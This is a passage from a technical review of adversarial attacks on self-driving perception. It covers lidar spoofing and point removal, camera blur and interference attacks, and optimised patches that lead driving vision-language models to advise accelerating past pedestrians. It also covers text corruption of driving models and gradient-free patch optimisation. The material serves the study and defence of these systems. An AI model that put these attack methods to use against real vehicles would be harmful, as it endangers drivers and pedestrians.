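The headline 56% reduction comes from one-step FGSM. PGD caused far larger errors, and those that remained would make a car undrivable. ResNet32's typical error was about 13° on clean images, but under PGD with ε = 0.01 it was about 125° without attention and 92° with it.

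The PGD results are also hard to interpret. Raising the limit 300-fold, from 0.01 to 3, increased the error by only 23% without attention and 4% with it. PGD at the smaller limit also did 14 times as much damage as FGSM at the larger one. Perhaps the limit did not constrain the attack properly. Nadella and colleagues did not adapt either attack to the attention branch, so the true benefit of attention may be smaller.

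### Voxels and pillars in lidar detectors

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, which most detectors first sort into a grid. Some use voxels, small boxes stacked in three dimensions. Others use pillars, columns that span the full height of the scene, which turns the scan into a view from above. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked two detectors of each kind. The table shows how much of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes, a public driving dataset:

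| Detector | Grid | Clean mAP, all classes | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |

Voxel detectors were much more vulnerable to shifted points, and pillar detectors to added ones. On a second dataset, Waymo, shifting points reduced the voxel detectors' precision for cars by about 90% and the pillar detectors' by less than 20%. This makes sense geometrically, because moving a point up or down can put it in a different voxel but never in a different pillar. The coarser pillars also discard detail that might distinguish added points from real ones.

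The detectors differ in more than their grids, and neither training nor clean accuracy was matched. PillarNeSt and CenterPoint are the closest pair because both locate objects by their centres, but PillarNeSt has a backbone pre-trained on photographs. The two newer detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, have much better clean scores than PointPillars, yet neither was consistently more robust than the older models. FocalFormer3D has a transformer meant to reduce missed objects, but it missed many under attack. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that attention spread the disturbance from distant points, but they did not test the same detector without attention.

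A black-box attack in the same study lowered precision by at most 2.6%, and Chandorkar and colleagues concluded that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks in general. A second study, published a month earlier, contradicts this. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated a roadside laser that either injects the points of a fake car or removes the points from a real one. The attacker needs no access to the detector. Using Waymo recordings, they tested nine detectors, including these six:

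| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | Fake car detected | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | One scan and camera images | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four scans | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| DSVT | One scan | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | Eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that were better at finding a car hidden by the removal attack were usually worse at rejecting a fake one. The removal attack deleted about 90% of the points in a 60° sector, while the fake car stood still on the road and consisted of 500 to 1,000 points. Extending CenterPoint from one scan to four, with the rest of the design largely unchanged, lowered misses of the hidden car from 77% to 59% but raised false detections of the fake one from 32% to 45%. Choosing how many detectors in an ensemble must agree involves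 the same trade-off.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false detections mainly to training. Developers often paste cars from one scan into another to give the detector more examples, and a laser attack does something very similar. The evidence is indirect. When Zhang and colleagues gave one detector a memory of earlier parts of the scan, misses fell slightly but false detections rose by about three points. Retraining the same detectors without the pasted cars would test the explanation more directly.

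Such studies are hard to combine because they use different attacks and training. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) provides a shared framework for attacking lidar detectors and segmentation networks, which could make matched comparisons easier. Results for lidar also don't carry over to systems that build a bird's-eye view from camera images, because those systems must estimate depth, which gives the attacker another target.

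### Does combining cameras and lidar help?

LoGoNet, the one sensor-fusion detector in *ATLAS*, combines camera and lidar data, but it did not reliably recover the right answer when an attack affected only the lidar and the camera data was still correct. It reported the fake car slightly more often than CenterPoint did, though no such car appeared in the camera images. When the laser removed every point in a 20° sector, LoGoNet missed the real car essentially every time.

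The scoring may exaggerate LoGoNet's failure to find the real car. Zhang and colleagues counted a car as missed unless a predicted box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.7. A detector could recognise the car in the camera image but place its box too inaccurately to count. An imprecise box is much more useful to planning software than no box. LoGoNet is also just one design, and a system that gave the camera more weight might do better.

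An attacker could also build one object that fools both sensors. Its shape would determine which lidar points return, and its shape and surface together would determine what the camera records. The attacker could optimise the shape and surface to minimise the fused system's confidence, much as a white-box attacker treats an ensemble as one network. Fusion makes this harder because the object has to satisfy more constraints, but one sensor can no longer be relied on to correct the other. Neither the laser attacks in *ATLAS* nor camera-only attacks test this case.

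### Two driving agents under attack

*AD²* tests fusion in complete driving systems. Transfuser and Interfuser are neural networks that take camera and lidar data and produce driving commands or a path to follow. The researchers ran both through the same 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. They attacked only the cameras and left the lidar untouched, using three methods:

- **Poltergeist** simulates sound waves that disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture.
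- **SNAL** adds faint perturbations that make object detectors find objects that aren't there.
- **ESIA** simulates electromagnetic interference that puts coloured strips across the image.

None of the attacks used information from the agents. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. Averaging the published scores over all settings of each attack gives:

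| Condition | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 74.2 |
| Poltergeist, 3 settings | 18.0 | 32.5 |
| SNAL, 6 settings | 28.6 | 51.5 |
| ESIA, 9 settings | 44.4 | 68.3 |

Blurring every frame gave the worst results, with Transfuser scoring 0.13 and Interfuser 1.47. Blurring one frame in eleven, or about two a second, left them with scores of 36 and 70, respectively. A working lidar did not prevent these failures.

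Interfuser did better on average under all three attacks, but this can't be credited to its neural network because it also has a safety controller that restricts the network's commands. *AD²* attributes Interfuser's advantage to this controller, which also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack. *AD²* used the agents' published weights, so their training was not matched, and their performance without an attack clearly differed.

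The individual scores are also noisy. Under the strongest ESIA setting, Transfuser scored 0.26 when the attack hit every frame, 100 when it hit every fourth frame and 21.6 when it hit every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine ESIA tests, which is better than its score without an attack. A single collision can lower a score by 40 points, so the result may depend on whether a strip covers a pedestrian or empty sky at a critical moment. Ranking the two designs would require many runs on many routes.

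A fairer test would give both agents the same safety controller, or remove it from Interfuser. If the controller explains the difference, it may be a more practical safeguard than a new architecture, because it can limit the damage from a perception error regardless of the cause. But the controller also depends on perception, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian that neither the cameras nor the lidar has detected.

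## Are vision-language models a more robust way to see the road?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one task, such as telling 43 traffic signs apart, from labelled driving images. A vision-language model (VLM) first learns from a huge, varied collection of pictures and text before being adapted to driving. It answers questions about an image in text, so the same model can name a sign, choose a steering direction or give a car's coordinates.

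### How text could help

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder, usually a transformer, turns the image into tokens. An adapter converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from the converted tokens and the question.

Many vision encoders come from CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. Let *v*(*x*) be the vector for an image and *t_c* the vector for a description of class *c*. CLIP can classify the image by comparing it with every description:

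$$\Pr(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(v(x), t_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(v(x), t_k)/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature τ sets how sharply the model separates similar scores. Suppose τ is 0.01, and a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with "stop sign" and 0.22 with "yield sign". If those are the only classes, "stop sign" gets a probability of 99.97%.

Broad pretraining might make such a model harder to fool because the encoder was trained on images of objects in shade, in rain and under dirt. Captions also describe what a thing is, so the encoder can learn to connect the red colour, the octagon and the lettering to one meaning, and an attacker may have to disturb all three. But the comparison between image and text is still differentiable. If a perturbation changes the two cosines to 0.24 and 0.25, the probability of "stop sign" drops to 27%.

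### Three driving tasks

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested six VLMs as driving perception. They later retitled the paper *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*. The models were three versions of LLaVA, plus MobileVLM, Qwen-VL and NVILA, and each had three tasks:

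- **Traffic signs:** name the sign in an image from GTSRB, the German benchmark.
- **Lane centring:** choose left, straight or right for an image from the CARLA simulator, with 6,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing.
- **Vehicle detection:** decide whether a CARLA image contains a car and give its bounding box, with 7,000 images for training and 3,000 for testing.

Pretraining alone did not produce a usable system. Before fine-tuning, the models identified 1% to 31% of signs and chose the right steering direction 21% to 51% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models by training them further on the driving images, using two arrangements. "Solo" uses a separate copy of the model for each task, while "tandem" trains one copy on all three tasks and has it answer three questions about three images in a single pass.

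The researchers attacked signs with shadows of optimised shape and darkness, lane centring with a road patch that looks like dirt, and vehicle detection with a camouflage pattern that covers a whole car. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack, with the VLM figures averaged over the six models:

| Task | Conventional network | VLMs, solo | VLMs, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | YOLOv5-cls: 94.9% → 55.8%; ViT-small: 96.2% → 23.1% | 95.2% → 82.5% | 96.0% → 84.8% |
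| Lane centring | CLRerNet: 90.9% → 50.5% | 95.3% → 87.5% | 94.4% → 86.3% |
| Vehicles | YOLOv5-dt: 97.0% → 62.3% | 95.2% → 89.8% | 94.5% → 88.9% |

The VLMs lost far less accuracy than the conventional networks, and one shared model (tandem) did about as well as three separate ones (solo). The average loss was 8.7 points for solo and 8.3 for tandem, both slightly above the "less than 8%" stated in the abstract. NVILA did best, losing 0.3 points or less on lane centring and vehicles. On signs, its solo version fell from 99% to 86%, although the paper elsewhere reports NVILA's accuracy on attacked signs as about 98%.

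Attention is unlikely to explain the difference, because ViT-small is a transformer and did worst. Size might explain it, since LLaVA-13B has several hundred times as many weights as ViT-small and the study includes no large conventional network. To test whether language matters, one could fine-tune a VLM's vision encoder alone, with an ordinary classifier on top, and run the same attacks.

The comparison with adversarial training also seems to put the conventional networks at a disadvantage. Adversarial training raised YOLOv5-cls's accuracy on shadowed signs from 56% to 69% but cut its clean accuracy from 95% to 74%. That 21-point loss is far above the average of 7.6 points that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10, so better training might have produced a stronger competitor.

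### Which model did the attacks target?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe their attacks as black-box but do not name the model on which they computed each one. They do list the networks targeted in the papers that introduced the attacks: a small sign classifier called GTSRB-CNN, OpenPilot's lane-centring network and the detector YOLOv3. Accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 2.5% on those three networks. YOLOv5-cls still scored 55.8%, which looks more like the result of an attack computed on a different network.

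*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), a follow-up paper, supports this reading. The researchers computed their attacks on GTSRB-CNN and a similar network for American signs, then tested them on four other networks. Under the shadow attacks, those networks still classified 57% to 71% of German signs correctly. The researchers call this setting "inherently transfer-based" and leave attacks with direct access to the deployed network to future work.

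The 2025 results therefore probably measure resistance to transfer attacks from conventional networks. NVILA's near-perfect score on camouflaged cars would then show that it isn't fooled by a pattern made for another detector, though it might be fooled by one optimised on NVILA itself.

The VLMs' lead also looks smaller against the second paper's best ordinary network, Swin-T, which scored 71.1% under shadows. That is 11 points below the average for VLMs used alone, whereas YOLOv5-cls was 27 points below. The comparison is rough because the shadows may differ between the two papers. Some of the published figures also need checking, because the reported effects of label smoothing and dropout on ViT-small in the first paper match those on Swin-T in the second to two decimal places, on both clean and shadowed signs.

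### Using the text only in training

The 2026 paper offers a way to get some of the benefit without running a VLM in the car. Its method, LAMDA, has a VLM describe each class of sign, and a fixed text encoder turns the descriptions and the class names into vectors. A conventional network then trains on ordinary images with two extra losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}$$

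The alignment loss pulls the features of each image towards the description of its class. The prototype loss gives partial credit to classes with similar names. After training, the text vectors are no longer needed, so the car runs a standard classifier at its usual speed.

On German signs, LAMDA raised accuracy under shadows by 3 to 13 points and under printed patches by 2 to 5. ViT-B/16 reached 76.3% under shadows, not far below the 79.6% of the weakest fine-tuned VLM. Training with the sign descriptions made a ResNet-18 12.5 points more accurate under shadows than ordinary training did. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, its accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training. This is good evidence that the meaning of the text helps, at least against transfer attacks.

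They also stuck a printed patch on a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks classified 6 of the 16 cases correctly, and the LAMDA versions got 12 right. All 16 cases involve the same sign, so the result is weak evidence about other signs and patches.

### Attacks on the driving models themselves

Researchers have attacked driving VLMs directly since at least 2024, when *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* came out. Most of the models they attack describe the whole scene or recommend an action, a broader task than naming a sign.

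Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in CARLA. The targets were three driving VLMs: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The attack needs no weights. It makes small random changes ε to the patch θ, submits the patched images to the model, and estimates a gradient from the answers:

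$$g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i) - J(\theta - \sigma\varepsilon_i)\right]\varepsilon_i$$

The loss *J* measures how much the model's answer differs in meaning from a sentence the attacker wants, such as advice to accelerate because the road is clear. With *N* = 20 and 150 steps, each patch took about 6,000 queries.

With a patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without one. At the crossing, the patch reduced the share of frames in which they mentioned the pedestrian from at least 90% to between 21% and 48%. The failures lasted six to eight consecutive frames, or three to four seconds, so waiting for several frames to agree would not have helped.

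In a second study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested each patch on all three models. The success rates at the crossing were:

| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

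An attacker who guessed the wrong model would still succeed in well over half of the frames. When several vision-language models were combined, attack success rates were still 58% to 64%. The researchers attribute about four-fifths of the vulnerability to the vision encoder, which suggests that changing the language model would not help much.

The true effect of optimising the patch may be smaller, because the comparison runs in the second study had no patch and so did not test how the models would react to a bus shelter covered in random noise. LeapVAD's patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, which would make sense if an odd-looking poster could disrupt the models without being optimised. A control with an unoptimised patch would show whether it can. The model rankings also differed between the two studies, with OmniDrive having the lowest overall success rate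 in the first and the highest in the second.

Digital attacks transfer as well. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that alters driving videos in two stages. The first disrupts the match between frames and their captions, and the second alters moving objects so that consecutive frames are no longer consistent. On 800 videos, the attack succeeded 71% of the time against Video-LLaVA, 84% against Qwen2.5-VL and 46% against Dolphins.

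These rates overstate the danger to a car. An attack counted as successful if the model's new description shared less than half its wording with the old one, and a harmless paraphrase can meet that criterion. The first stage also allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Video-LLaVA is a special case because the researchers computed the attack partly on LanguageBind, whose encoder Video-LLaVA uses, so the attacker already had much of the target model.

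Dolphins was the most robust model in this comparison, and Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that its training on driving scenes protects it. But they also cite ADVEDM, an attack that succeeded against Dolphins 86% of the time with full access to the model.

Other attacks involve different objects and larger models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a camouflage pattern that pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value. The pattern caused wrong driving commands in several models and from many viewpoints. *PhysPatch* (2025) optimises a patch's shape, position and content together to attack general-purpose models with up to 90 billion weights. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests hard-to-see perturbations on the driving model SimLingo in closed-loop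 simulation.

Attackers can also target a vision-language model's text input. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) left the camera images unchanged and corrupted only the text given to Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models, by scrambling words or changing letters and capitals. In closed-loop simulation, this altered the car's path in up to 72% of cases. Simple filtering of the text removed much of the problem, and a perception module that uses a fixed question would avoid it.

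### What the attacker needs to know

A fine-tuned VLM appears to be more robust than a conventional sign network when the attacker has only a conventional sign classifier to design the attack with. Shadows designed this way lowered the solo VLMs' scores by 13 points on average, compared with 39 and 73 points for the two conventional networks.

That attacker could easily be stronger. Few carmakers will train a vision encoder from scratch, and the popular encoders are public. Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuned models inherit the weaknesses of their pretrained encoder. An attacker could therefore optimise a patch on several public encoders without seeing the car's own weights, so keeping the fine-tuned model secret is a weak defence.

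Vision-language models have no measured advantage against an attacker who knows the model. Nobody appears to have run a white-box attack on the fine-tuned sign readers, and direct attacks on other driving VLMs have usually succeeded. The most promising remedy is adversarial training, which is already a familiar defense. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles with Vision-Language Models* (Fime, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared vision encoders and found that the most resilient was Sim-CLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples.

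### A second opinion for the detector

In *A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks*, Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2024) explored using these models to identify attacks on a car's perception. MohajerAnsari and colleagues proposed running a VLM alongside the conventional system and sending both outputs to the planning software. They did not test the combination or say what the car should do when the two disagree.

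Their accuracy figures give some idea of how it would perform on signs. YOLOv5-cls misread 44% of shadowed signs and the solo NVILA misread 14%. Even if YOLOv5-cls also misread every sign that NVILA did, NVILA would still be right on about two-thirds of the signs that YOLOv5-cls got wrong, and the disagreement could trigger a warning. The two would also disagree on 4% to 6% of ordinary signs, which would cause false alarms.

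Slow processing limits what the second model can do. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres. NVILA took 80 milliseconds, within the researchers' target of 100, but a car's computer would be slower. Storing LLaVA-7B's weights at lower precision increased its time per image to 2.2 seconds with 8 bits and 11.7 seconds with 4. NVILA occupies 15 gigabytes, and three solo copies occupy 46. A system could wait for a second reading of a sign, which stays in view for several seconds, but not when a car ahead brakes suddenly.

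The second model also gives an attacker a new target. If the car acts on either system's output, a billboard that fools the VLM may be enough to make the car swerve or brake. Sending the VLM only a cropped image of each sign would exclude the billboard, but it would not stop an attack that uses a sticker on the sign itself. An attacker who knows both systems can also optimise one sticker to fool them both, as Zhu and colleagues did with several detectors.

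Mahmood and colleagues' joint attack on a transformer and a CNN succeeded on most images, even though attacks rarely transferred between the two. Trying the same joint attack on a sign classifier and a vision-language model would be the most useful next experiment, and the code and data for the fine-tuned models are already public.
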